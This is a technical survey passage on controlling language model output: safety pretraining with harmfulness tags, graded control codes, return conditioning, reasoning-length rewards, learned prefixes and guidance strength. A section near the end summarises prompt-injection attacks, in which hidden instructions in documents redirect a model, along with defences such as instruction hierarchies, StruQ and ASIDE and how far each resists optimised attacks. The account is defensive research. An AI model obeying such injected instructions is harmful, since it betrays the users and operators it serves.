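Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared deletion with other treatments of unsafe text in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They measured how often a model complied with harmful requests after extra fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. This kind of training has nothing to do with safety, but it often weakens a model's refusals. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above it:

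| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text, rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus texts on why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | About 8% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think the model hadn't seen enough unsafe text to learn how to respond to it.

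The harmfulness tag in the last row is a special token that a program scatters through unsafe passages, at 5 percent of positions, and never adds to safe ones. The model learns to predict the tag along with the text. During generation, a search program called SafeBeam keeps several draft continuations and, after each new token, checks the predicted probability that the tag comes next, without putting the tag in the input. It drops the half of the drafts with the highest tag probability and keeps the most likely of the rest. The search therefore estimates explicitly how bad a draft is, while a "good" code leaves the network to account for that.

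The last step in the table seems to combine the tags with this search, so it doesn't show what the tags would do alone. When the researchers added tags only during fine-tuning, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded, and they conclude that tags have to be present from pretraining. But the model with late tags apparently had ordinary pretraining, without the rewritten texts and refusals, so it should be compared with the 38.8 percent in the first row. Late tags then lower the rate by about 9 percentage points, and early tags lower it by about 12 from a lower starting level. Early tags still have the larger effect, but the difference is smaller than comparing 30 percent with 8 percent suggests.

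*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared adding the safety data and tags from the start of pretraining with adding them after 20 or 60 percent of it. With SafeBeam, the earliest start gave the safest models in most tests, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. It also led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. With ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the tags, a later start usually worked better. Later starts also did better with SafeBeam against adversarial text optimised for each model. Starting earlier meant more safety data overall, but the results didn't improve steadily with the amount, so timing probably matters in itself.

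### Grades from 0 to 9

Labels can also express degrees. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) graded chat replies from 0 to 9 on seven properties, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. The control code is a string that lists a grade for each property, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

The researchers trained a model to predict the ratings that people had given to 48,800 conversations. They used this grader to grade the same conversations and 348,600 unrated ones. They then trained a second model to write each reply from the request and the grades. This model wrote new replies with the quality set to 9, the grader graded them, and the researchers trained the model again on the results. They labeled each new reply with the grade it received, such as 6, rather than the requested 9, so the code still described the text correctly.

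GPT-4 scored each model's answers to 80 questions, and the researchers expressed the total as a percentage of ChatGPT's total at the time. A model fine-tuned on the rated conversations without grades scored 79.7 percent. Adding the human grades raised this to 96.2, by far the largest gain of any step. Later, replacing the human grades with the grader's predictions raised the score from 98.1 to 102.7. Dong and colleagues think the grader evened out the human raters' mistakes and differences in strictness.

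Part of the score may reflect length, because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers and the finished model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's. If longer replies also had higher quality grades in the training data, the extra length would be a side effect of asking for quality. Twelve human judges also preferred the model's answers, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

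The toxicity grade gives a more direct test of control. On 100 provocative prompts, the average score from a separate toxicity classifier rose with the setting:

| Toxicity requested | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Scores rose with the setting, but the highest setting scored only 1.6 times as high as the lowest. Humour changed more abruptly. When asked for a joke, the model told one at setting 9 but said at 6 or below that it didn't know any. Numerical grades may therefore not give smooth, proportional control.

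*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM method doesn't explicitly make the reply match the requested grades. A revised version generates several replies and trains the model towards the distribution that the grader implies. Results also depend on the implementation. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a modified version of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and produced text with very high perplexity. SteerLM is still used for comparison, including for the Mancelle models of Castillo and colleagues.

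### Asking for a score the data do not contain

Asking for quality 9 resembles return-conditioned learning, a method from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to act from rewards. The training data are recordings of past attempts at a task, such as a simulated robot's attempts to walk. Each recording has a return, the total reward the attempt earned. A model learns to predict the next action from the current situation and the return that eventually followed. To use the trained model, one asks for a high return and carries out the actions it predicts.

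Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the ideal result as

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ an action, $g$ the requested return, and $\beta$ the behaviour that produced the recordings. This is the same use of Bayes' rule as for the "good" label. The model favours actions that often preceded the requested return, which may not be the actions with the best average result.

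Suppose one action always returns 0.9, while another returns 1 with a 10 percent chance and otherwise 0. If the user asks for a return of 1, the model always picks the second action, because only that action has ever produced a 1. Its average return is then 0.1 instead of 0.9. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes this kind of failure as a mismatch between the outcome someone requests and the goal they use to judge the result.

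The two agree when the outcome is either success or failure and the goal is to succeed as often as possible. The method's weakness is then that it may change the behaviour too little.

A language model can face such a gamble in the scores, though not in its choice of tokens, because a token it chooses always appears. If all raters give a sound answer an 8, while 40 percent give a joke a 9 and the rest give it a 3, the joke averages only 5.4. Yet a model that learned from the individual ratings would tell jokes when someone asks for a 9. SteerLM's grader reduces this risk by giving each reply its most likely grade, which would be 3 for the joke.

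Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound how far the average result can fall short of the request, assuming unlimited data and a model that fits them perfectly:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ limits the chance that an action has an unusual effect, $\alpha$ is the smallest probability of the requested return in the data from any starting situation, and $H$ is the number of steps. The user also has to reduce the requested return as rewards come in, so that it matches the return still to be earned. If actions always have the same effect, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model can deliver any return that occurs in the data. As the requested return becomes rarer, $1/\alpha$ grows and the guarantee weakens. Real datasets are also finite, so the model has few examples of a rare return to learn from.

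For a return that never occurs, both probabilities in the fraction are zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training doesn't constrain what a model does when asked for a return far above any in its data. The user hopes the model has learned how actions change as returns rise and can continue the trend.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested such requests on a simulated walking robot. With a simple network trained on mostly poor recordings, the robot's return rose with the requested return up to around the best in the data, then dropped sharply. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, performed much better on the higher requests. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it could ignore an unfamiliar return because the return was a separate token.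 When they merged the return with the description of the situation so that the transformer could no longer ignore it, its performance also collapsed.

Language models usually process control codes as separate tokens, so an impossible grade may do no harm. But if the grade has no effect, the model won't write better than the best it has learned. When Dong and colleagues generated new replies, they avoided the problem by requesting only combinations of grades that occurred in their data.

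### Teaching a model to reason for a requested length

A program can count tokens exactly, so raters can't disagree about length labels. A length code can still fail, as the one for summaries did. For models that write out their reasoning, developers also lack examples of good reasoning at every length for each problem, and usually have only the problem and the correct answer.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, therefore used reinforcement learning. They added a sentence such as "Think for 1024 tokens." to each mathematics problem, let the model write a solution and gave it a reward:

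$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{requested}} - n_{\text{written}}|$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second subtracts $\alpha$ for every token above or below the requested number $n_{\text{requested}}$. The researchers set $\alpha = 0.0003$, so missing the length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. Writing 1,000 tokens too many therefore raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points.

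The researchers drew the requested length at random between 100 and 4,000 for every problem. This isn't conditional training, because the number is chosen before the text is generated and doesn't describe an existing text. The length can't be predicted from the problem, so the model has to use the number to avoid the penalty. The random draw removes the correlation between input and length that made the length codes for summaries and headlines easy to ignore.

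Many users only want to limit the cost. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as an upper limit:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] \cdot \operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(n_{\text{requested}} - n_{\text{written}}) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. With the same $\alpha$, the reward for a correct answer is 0.5 at exactly the permitted length, 0.8 if the answer is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. A wrong answer gets no reward at any length. The model can therefore use fewer tokens on easy problems and more of its allowance on hard ones, while the exact version has to fill the requested length even after it has found the answer.

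### How closely length follows the request

L1 has 1.5 billion parameters and trained only on mathematics. Aggarwal and Welleck requested 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens and report an average error of about 3 percent on mathematics. But they compare the average length with the request, so answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which doesn't allow this, was much larger:

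| Questions | Error of the average length | Root-mean-square error | Root-mean-square error after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3% | 18% | 10% |
| General reasoning | 21% | 31% | 17% |
| General knowledge | 41% | 43% | 33% |

Control was weaker on subjects that the length training did not cover. The largest errors came from requests for long reasoning about general-knowledge questions, where there is often little to work out. Another 500 training steps improved control everywhere but slightly reduced accuracy at long lengths. The researchers suspect accuracy fell because the model became less likely to exceed the requested length on hard problems.

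Accuracy rises with length, but each additional token helps less. On mathematics, each doubling of the length added about the same number of percentage points. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a difficult school competition, the exact version solved 22.5 percent of the problems, but only 12.3 percent when limited to 1,024 tokens.

One problem, finding the square root of 324² + 432², shows how the extra length can help. When asked for 512 tokens, the model added the squares incorrectly, got 391,600 and answered about 625.6. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it reached the correct sum of 291,600, checked the square root and answered 540. Across many solutions, words associated with checking and correction were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512.

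Training a model to fit its reasoning to a limit works better than enforcing the limit during generation. An earlier method, S1, cuts the reasoning off at the limit or inserts "Wait" to prolong it. L1, which is trained to follow length requests, was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1 at 512 and 1,024 tokens. When following exact lengths, L1 was only about 1 point less accurate than a model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length requests. L1-Max matched that model's accuracy.

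The Korean company Naver soon adopted the method. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained its reasoning model with both rewards, first for exact lengths and then for upper limits. It used only five lengths, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, to help the model learn faster.

### Switches and effort levels

Most users choose between quick and careful answers, or pick an effort level, rather than request a number of tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, let users turn reasoning on or off by writing "/think" or "/no_think" in a message. Alibaba had fine-tuned the models on examples with each flag, leaving the reasoning section empty after "/no_think". This is conditional training with a two-valued code. Some examples with reasoning had no flag, a form of signal dropout that made reasoning the default.

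A program could also turn reasoning off with a prefix, by writing the empty reasoning section itself so that the model starts with its answer. This would guarantee that the section is empty, whereas the flag relies on the model to leave it empty. With either method, the model could still work through the problem at length in its answer.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, also from 2025, have low, medium and high levels of reasoning effort. The developer sets the level with a short line in the system prompt, and higher levels produce longer reasoning on average. Unlike a token count, "medium" doesn't specify a length for any one answer. A developer can therefore test whether high effort produces longer and more accurate answers than low effort across many problems, but not whether a single answer complied with the setting.

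This vagueness can be useful because problems differ in how much reasoning they need. An effort level can set how much improvement in accuracy justifies using more tokens. For example, the model might continue only while another 1,000 tokens would raise its chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. At that setting, it would stop early on simple arithmetic and go on much longer with a competition problem. A lower effort level would require a larger improvement. A user who needs a firm limit on cost still has to set a maximum number of tokens, which risks cutting off the answer.

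## Learned prefixes and adjustable steering strength

A learned prefix consists of vectors that developers have to find by training. These vectors correspond to no words, so a user can't read the prefix and edit it as text, the way they can change the number in a code such as "Rating: 4.0".

### Training the vectors and freezing the model

The vectors work through attention, the step in which a transformer uses earlier text. In each layer, every token has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The token that the model is processing also has a query vector $q$, which the layer compares with the keys of all tokens so far:

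$$w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

(This leaves out a scaling constant.) If a token's key matches the query well, its weight $w_i$ is large and its value contributes more to the output.

The model computes the keys and values of ordinary tokens from the text. Li and Liang put a few extra key–value pairs in front of the input at every layer and learn their numbers directly. Training adjusts only these numbers, using the gradient of the usual loss on each example's target.

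GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, with 1,024 numbers in each key and each value. One position in the learned prefix takes 49,152 numbers, and five positions take about 246,000, compared with 345 million in the model. Adjusting the prefix numbers directly made training unstable, so Li and Liang used a large network to produce them from a smaller set of numbers during training, then discarded that network.

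On a task that turns tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, the learned prefix scored 69.7 BLEU, slightly more than the 68.2 for fine-tuning the whole model. The prefix has trained vectors at every layer. When the researchers trained vectors only at the input and let the model compute the higher layers from them, the score was at most 62.2. On news summarisation, the learned prefix scored lower than fine-tuning, 35.1 against 37.3 on ROUGE-L, which, like BLEU, measures overlap with a reference text. But when the training articles were news and the test articles were about sport, the prefix scored higher, 31.5 against 30.3. Leaving the model unchanged may preserve knowledge that helps with unfamiliar topics, though Li and Liang call the reason an open question.

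### What learned prefixes share with control codes

A developer can train a learned prefix for four-star reviews with the same labelled data and loss that would teach a model the control code "Rating: 4.0". Unlike teaching the code, training the prefix changes only the prefix and not the model. Removing the prefix therefore restores the original model exactly, so there is no need for signal dropout.

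The drawback of learned prefixes is that nobody can read the vectors to check what they do, or write new ones by hand. CTRL's users could invent a web address for a page that didn't exist to steer the model, but someone with a learned prefix for four-star reviews who wants three-star ones has to collect examples and train a new prefix.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DTPA*, measured what this training gains over a written label. They used both kinds of signal in the same steering system, built on GPT-2 medium:

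| Property | Written label, example | Result with written label | Result with learned prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | "Very positive:" | 97.4% correct | 96.8% correct |
| Topic | "Sports-related:" | 80.3% correct | 97.2% correct |
| Low toxicity | "Very nontoxic:" | Toxicity 26.3 | Toxicity 18.5 |

A written label was enough for sentiment, but the learned prefix was far better for topics. The label's wording also mattered, as "Positive:" without "Very" reached only 91.3 percent. A developer can try different wordings of a written label in minutes.

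### One set of vectors for each value

Li and Liang trained one prefix per task. In *CONTROL PREFIXES for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, Clive, Cao and Rei (2021) kept such a task prefix and added a smaller one for each value of a label, such as the subject category of the input. For each example, the program puts the vectors for that example's label in front of the task prefix. The language model stays frozen.

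On WebNLG, where the task is to describe facts from an encyclopaedia, the extra vectors raised BLEU from 61.73 to 61.94. On DART, a broader dataset of the same kind, the gain was 0.75 points. These scores measure the quality of the descriptions, not whether a user could change them by choosing another label. The small gain on WebNLG is unsurprising, since the category is largely clear from the facts and the label adds little information. There was no gain for categories missing from the training data.

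Training each learned prefix separately has a weakness when the goal is to steer. A prefix trained on positive film reviews learns to make film reviews likely, and so does one trained on negative reviews. Most of what they learn is the same. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, therefore trained the prefixes together and added a second loss. For a text $y$ with the label $c$, it is

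$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\log \frac{p(y \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} p(y \mid c')}$$

where the sum covers all labels, assumed equally common. The loss falls when the correct prefix makes the text likelier than the other prefixes do. Making film reviews likelier under both prefixes doesn't help, because the fraction stays the same. The ordinary loss keeps a weight of 0.8 and the new one gets 0.2.

| Property | Trained separately | Trained together | Perplexity, separately | Perplexity, together |
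|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 65.1% | 79.9% | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| Positive sentiment | 75.5% | 83.3% | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| One of 4 news topics | 85.5% | 91.6% | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| One of 14 encyclopaedia topics | 56.5% | 90.3% | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 51.7% | 21.7% | 78.7 | 85.3 |

The gain was largest with 14 topics, where a prefix has to distinguish its topic from many others. But the separately trained prefixes were a weak baseline for negative sentiment. They reached 65.1 percent, compared with 71.6 percent from writing "This is a negative review:" before the text.

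Human judges also saw a loss of quality that the perplexity for sentiment didn't show. When they picked the best-written of four texts, they chose the one from the jointly trained prefixes 22 percent of the time and the one from the written sentence 38 percent of the time. For sentiment, they chose the jointly trained prefixes slightly more often, 34 percent against 29. The judges agreed only modestly, so the smaller difference is uncertain.

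Learned prefixes can be combined by concatenating them, even though they are not human-readable. Qian and colleagues combined a sentiment prefix with a prefix for one of the 14 topics. A topic prefix alone produced on-topic text 90 percent of the time, but this fell to 65 percent with the negative prefix added and 71 percent with the positive one. Training for both properties together raised these figures to 77 and 73 percent and improved sentiment control, but more than doubled perplexity.

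### Turning a signal up or down

A developer can also strengthen a signal without any further training. At each step, the program runs the model twice, once with the signal $c$ and once without it, and scales the difference. Leaving out the task input $x$ for brevity, the new score for each possible next token is

$$\log p'(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

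The program then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. The number $\gamma$ is the steering strength. The signal has no effect at 0, its normal effect at 1, and an exaggerated effect above 1. A negative $\gamma$ steers away from the signal.

Suppose the signal is a code for five-star reviews. It raises the probability of "superb" from 0.02 to 0.08 and lowers that of "good" from 0.50 to 0.40. The first token becomes 4 times as likely and the second 0.8 times. Each further unit of strength multiplies their weights by those same factors:

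| Strength $\gamma$ | Weight of "superb" | Weight of "good" | "Superb" compared with "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.005 | 0.625 | 1/125 as likely |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1/25 as likely |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1/5 as likely |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | Equally likely |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.256 | 5 times as likely |

These weights have not yet been rescaled to sum to 1. At $\gamma = 2$, if the combined probability of all other tokens rises from 0.48 to 0.52, with each rising by the same factor, their combined weight is about 0.56. The weights then total 1.20, so "superb" and "good" each get a probability of about 0.27.

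By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two probabilities for a token shows how strongly that token points to the signal, so a strength of 2 counts the same evidence twice at each step. Applying the formula token by token doesn't give exactly the same distribution over whole texts as counting each complete text's evidence twice, because the program rescales the probabilities at every step without accounting for how the text could continue. Removing a banned word at each step fails to match the ideal distribution for the same reason.

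The method came from image generation, where it is called classifier-free guidance. Image models need special training with the signal left out of some examples. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* that ordinary language models don't need this, because they can already continue a text whose beginning is missing. A model that has always seen a label in training still needs it, because the formula relies on the model's predictions without a label, which may otherwise be poor.

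### Choosing what to subtract

The formula strengthens every difference between the two runs, including unwanted ones. If one run uses a prefix trained on positive film reviews and the other uses no prefix, the text becomes more positive but also more like a film review.

*Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by training a second prefix on all the reviews, regardless of sentiment, and using it in place of the run without a signal. Both prefixes make film reviews likely, so that effect largely cancels, and $\gamma$ amplifies the remaining difference in sentiment.

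| Method | Sentiment correct | Perplexity | Topic correct | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned prefix | 71.9% | 21.8 | 84.8% | 36.4 |
| Focused, subtracting the general prefix | 80.3% | 20.5 | 86.5% | 34.1 |
| Focused, subtracting plain GPT-2 | 67.9% | 22.4 | 83.7% | 37.2 |
| Focused, with jointly trained prefixes | 89.0% | 22.7 | 86.7% | 40.9 |

In the third row, subtracting plain GPT-2 did worse than subtracting nothing, which supports the explanation. But the method removed only some of the unwanted influence. A classifier with four news topics had assigned nearly all the film reviews to science and technology, presumably because it had no better category. Texts from the ordinary learned prefix scored 91 out of 100 for that topic, and those from the focused version still scored about 85. Adding joint training raised the sentiment score by almost nine points but didn't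 change the topic score, so that part of the gain must have another cause.

Because Ma and colleagues train each prefix separately, they can add a new property without retraining the others. To control topic, sentiment and toxicity together, they add the adjusted scores for all three. The resulting texts had the requested property 86.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 77.0 percent for texts generated with jointly trained prefixes placed one after another.

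### Steering away from a description

A negative strength is useful when the unwanted text is easier to describe than its opposite. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) uses a sentence saying that the following text is threatening, profane or full of stereotypes. The model is run on the opening of a text with and without this sentence in front, and setting the strength to −1 favours tokens that the sentence makes less likely.

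The test used OPT-6.7B, a model without instruction training, and the 1,000 most toxic openings in a large collection. With a negative steering strength, the average toxicity score of the continuations fell from 0.375 to 0.299. Stating in the prompt that the text is *not* threatening or profane raised the score to 0.441, perhaps because the sentence still contains words associated with such text. Current chat models would probably respond better to such a request. Human judges also found the negative strength effective, calling 44 percent of the steered continuations toxic, down from 56 percent.

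The same method reduced bias in choosing between "he" and "she" for people in 40 occupations. The average distance from an even split fell from 0.201 to 0.157 at a strength of −1 and to 0.149 at −1.5. It rose again at stronger settings, reaching 0.164 at −5.

For positive strengths, Pei and colleagues took the openings of favourable film reviews and steered the continuations towards negative sentiment:

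| Strength | Negative continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 52.5 |
| 1 | 41.2% | 56.0 |
| 2 | 63.1% | 68.4 |
| 3 | 46.6% | 88.3 |
| 5 | 47.8% | 194.4 |

Doubling the normal strength helped a great deal, but going further made both the control and the writing worse. A strength of 1 is the same as adding the sentence, yet a separate test of adding the sentence gave only 30.7 percent. With 1,000 openings, chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap, so comparing results within the table is safer than comparing them with the separate test.

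### Why strong steering damages the text

The worked example shows how fluency breaks down. Suppose the five-star code also raises the probability of some meaningless token from one in a million to one in 10,000. At normal strength, the token would almost never appear. At $\gamma = 3$, its weight is 0.000001 × 100³, or 1, which is nearly a third of the total weight when added to the example's other tokens. The model's probability estimates for very rare tokens are also unreliable, so a large ratio between two such estimates may be meaningless.

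A common remedy is to remove unlikely tokens before scaling the difference. Ma and colleagues do this using the probabilities from the run with the specific prefix. This would remove the meaningless token, but scaling could still exaggerate the choice among the remaining plausible tokens.

Strong steering can produce text that is fluent and on topic but factually absurd. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues gave a model the label for a personal blog on fashion and the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At normal strength, the model wrote that he threatened the assassins' power, then moved on to Roman clothing. At strength 2, it gave the reason as "his taste in makeup", and at strength 4, that "he wore too much jewelry".

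In the same study, a more moderate strength of 1.5 raised GPT-4o's ratings. For texts about health, a topic label raised the average rating from 8.01 to 8.26 at normal strength and to 9.07 at 1.5. The model trained without labels won only one comparison at 1.5, scoring 7.04 on history texts against 6.45 with a quality label. Fan and colleagues chose 1.5 by comparing the judge's scores at several strengths, which may slightly inflate the results.

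### Strengthening an ordinary prompt

Sanchez and colleagues used the whole prompt as the signal. At a steering strength of 1.5, LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, improved from 73.6 to 81.3 percent on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, scored 77.9 percent. LLaMA-7B also improved on five of eight other tests but did worse on three, including a trivia test where it fell from 56.0 to 52.7 percent. The trivia result makes sense if the method mainly steers a model towards its prompt, since the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

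To test instruction following, the researchers used GPT4All, a small chat model, and replaced part of its default system prompt, for example by asking for a sad response. To strengthen only the edit, they compared the run with the edited prompt against a run with the default one. At $\gamma = 3$, the best setting tried, people judged the strengthened version better at following the system prompt 75 percent of the time. Its relevance to the user's question didn't suffer until $\gamma$ reached 4. Because the 611 votes were spread over six settings, the 75 percent figure has a margin of error of several percentage points.

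In programming tests with CodeGen-350M, a small code model, raising the strength from 1 to 1.1 increased the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 11.0 to 11.8 percent, but reduced the share solved at least once in 100 attempts from 22.0 to 20.1 percent. At a strength of 2, both shares were clearly lower, at 8.6 and 17.6 percent. Stronger steering reduces variety by concentrating the samples on fewer programs, so the model may never solve a problem it used to solve occasionally.

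Running the model twice per token also takes about twice the computation. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the time per text rose from 1.3 to 2.5 seconds. Sanchez and colleagues argue that this can still be worthwhile, because a model run this way performed about as well as one twice its size and needed less memory. They found no significant difference on five of nine tests, and each model did better on two of the other four. But finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that the two perform equally.

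The method also requires access to the model's token scores at every step, which Pei and colleagues note is inconvenient to get through some commercial services. Developers who run the model themselves can offer steering strength as a setting, as with the Mancelle models.

### Losing control as the text grows

Control can vary over a long text even when the steering strength is fixed. Yang and colleagues studied this with Air-Decoding, an earlier method that also compares several runs. To steer towards positive sentiment, it runs the model with a positive prefix, with a negative prefix and with neither. It compares the first two runs to measure how strongly each possible token suggests positive sentiment, then adjusts the probabilities from the third run accordingly.

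The share of texts on the intended topic fell from 96 percent at 64 tokens to 87 percent at 256. In the longer texts, accuracy was 93 percent for the first half and 86 percent for the second. The model's attention to the learned prefix also declined as the text grew.

Some decline is what simple arithmetic would predict. If a token attended equally to everything before it, a 20-token prefix would receive 40 percent of the attention when the whole sequence is 50 tokens long, and only 7 percent at 280. Yang and colleagues counteract this by multiplying the prefix's attention weights, before rescaling, by

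$$\left(\frac{l}{l_{\text{prefix}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $l$ is the current length of the whole sequence and $l_{\text{prefix}}$ that of the prefix. They set $\beta$ to 1/2 for sentiment and topic. In the example with 280 tokens, the factor is about 3.7 and the prefix's share rises from 7 to 22 percent. The correction therefore slows the decline without stopping it. They apply a similar boost to the user's opening in the run without a prefix, so that the text doesn't drift away from it.

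| Maximum length | Topic, Air-Decoding | Topic, corrected | Sentiment, Air-Decoding | Sentiment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 96.2% | 97.1% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| 128 tokens | 92.0% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| 192 tokens | 89.0% | 91.0% | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| 256 tokens | 87.0% | 89.1% | 92.5% | 97.4% |

For sentiment, the corrected system hardly weakened. But it also used written labels such as "Very positive:", which had already worked better than the learned prefix on short texts, so attention may not fully explain the result. For topics, where both systems used learned prefixes, accuracy still fell by about 8 points between 64 and 256 tokens, compared with about 9 for the uncorrected system.

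Fluency also fell, with perplexity at 256 tokens rising from about 23 to between 33 and 34 for both properties. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger focus on the prefix, but in their tests on 50-token texts, boosting only the prefix left perplexity for sentiment at 29.6, while boosting only the user's opening raised it to 38.8. A developer might therefore keep most of the fluency by boosting only the prefix, although accuracy on those short texts was slightly higher with both boosts.

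The toxicity results cast more doubt on attention as the main cause of weaker control. Toxicity rose from 19.5 at 64 tokens to 23.6 at 256, and the correction lowered it by only 0.1 at every length, even though attention to the prefix increased. The researchers used a smaller boost here and suspect that the learned prefixes were weak to begin with. Another possibility is that once a few sentences drift off course, they influence everything that follows, because they remain in the context even when the prefix gets more attention.

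## A separate input channel for the steering signal

A control code or learned prefix shares the model's attention with all the other text in the input, some of which the user may not have written. If a shop gives its model a code for polite replies and a customer pastes in a page of insults or asks for a rude answer, the code has to compete with the customer's text. Castillo and colleagues tried to avoid this competition in their Mancelle models by giving the steering signal its own input.

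### Marking instructions within one sequence

The harmful version of this problem is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions someone has hidden in a document or web page. Most remedies keep all the text in a single sequence and help the model tell the sources apart.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. The original hierarchy had three levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five and states that no published method had gone beyond three or four.

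In *StruQ* (2024), a program puts the instruction and the data into separate parts of a structured query, and fine-tuning teaches the model to answer queries in that format. The models resisted a wide range of attacks written by people. They also did better than before against attacks found by optimisation, but weren't secure against them.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the vectors that represent data tokens. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and rotated each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The word "knife" in a pasted review then enters the model as a different vector from "knife" in an instruction, so the model can distinguish the two without relying on context. After ordinary fine-tuning without any examples of attacks, the average success rate of hidden instructions fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on the test with the largest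 relative improvement and from 45 to 36 percent on the test with the smallest. The method requires every token to be labeled as instruction or data in advance, and the tests covered only single exchanges.

All three methods leave instructions and data in the same sequence. Mancelle's steering signal never enters the text sequence at all.

### Describing a segment by its features

Castillo and colleagues cut educational web pages into segments of 128 tokens, using the tokenizer of Gemma 3, a Google model they used to analyse the text. Mancelle has a smaller vocabulary, so the same segment takes about 256 of its tokens.

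They described each segment with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates another model's internal activations into a long list of features, most of them zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, define it by two steps:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at one token, $z$ the much longer list of features, and $\hat{x}$ an attempt to reconstruct $x$ from them. The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, and the $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Training minimises

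$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where the last term counts the nonzero features and $\lambda$ sets how heavily they count. Because the network can use only a few features per token, many of them come to respond to one recognisable subject, such as mortgages. Nobody chooses the subjects beforehand. People or language models label the features later by looking at texts that activate them.

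Castillo and colleagues ran each segment through Gemma separately, so that its features couldn't reflect earlier text, and recorded the highest value that each feature reached. More than a thousand were active in an average segment. Many were redundant or had no clear meaning, so the researchers reduced the list:

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| The autoencoder's full list | 65,536 features |
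| Drop features that are very rare, very common or unclear | 16,261 features |
| Merge features with nearly the same description | 4,304 groups |
| Merge related groups | 1,714 groups |
| Keep the groups that best cover the training text, with at most about 100 active per segment | 844 units, containing 7,208 features |

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged which features were clear. The researchers inspected 150 features themselves and agreed with its judgments about 80 percent of the time.

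The large vocabulary is meant to spare developers from committing to particular labels too early. If they choose a handful before pretraining, as Korbak and colleagues did with "good" and "bad", they can't add another later without retraining. With 844 units, they can describe a new concept by combining existing units.

The signal for a segment marks some units as positive, meaning present in the segment, and some as negative, meaning absent, and leaves out the rest. The positive units are those most active compared with their usual level, and the negative ones are normally a random sample of the inactive units.

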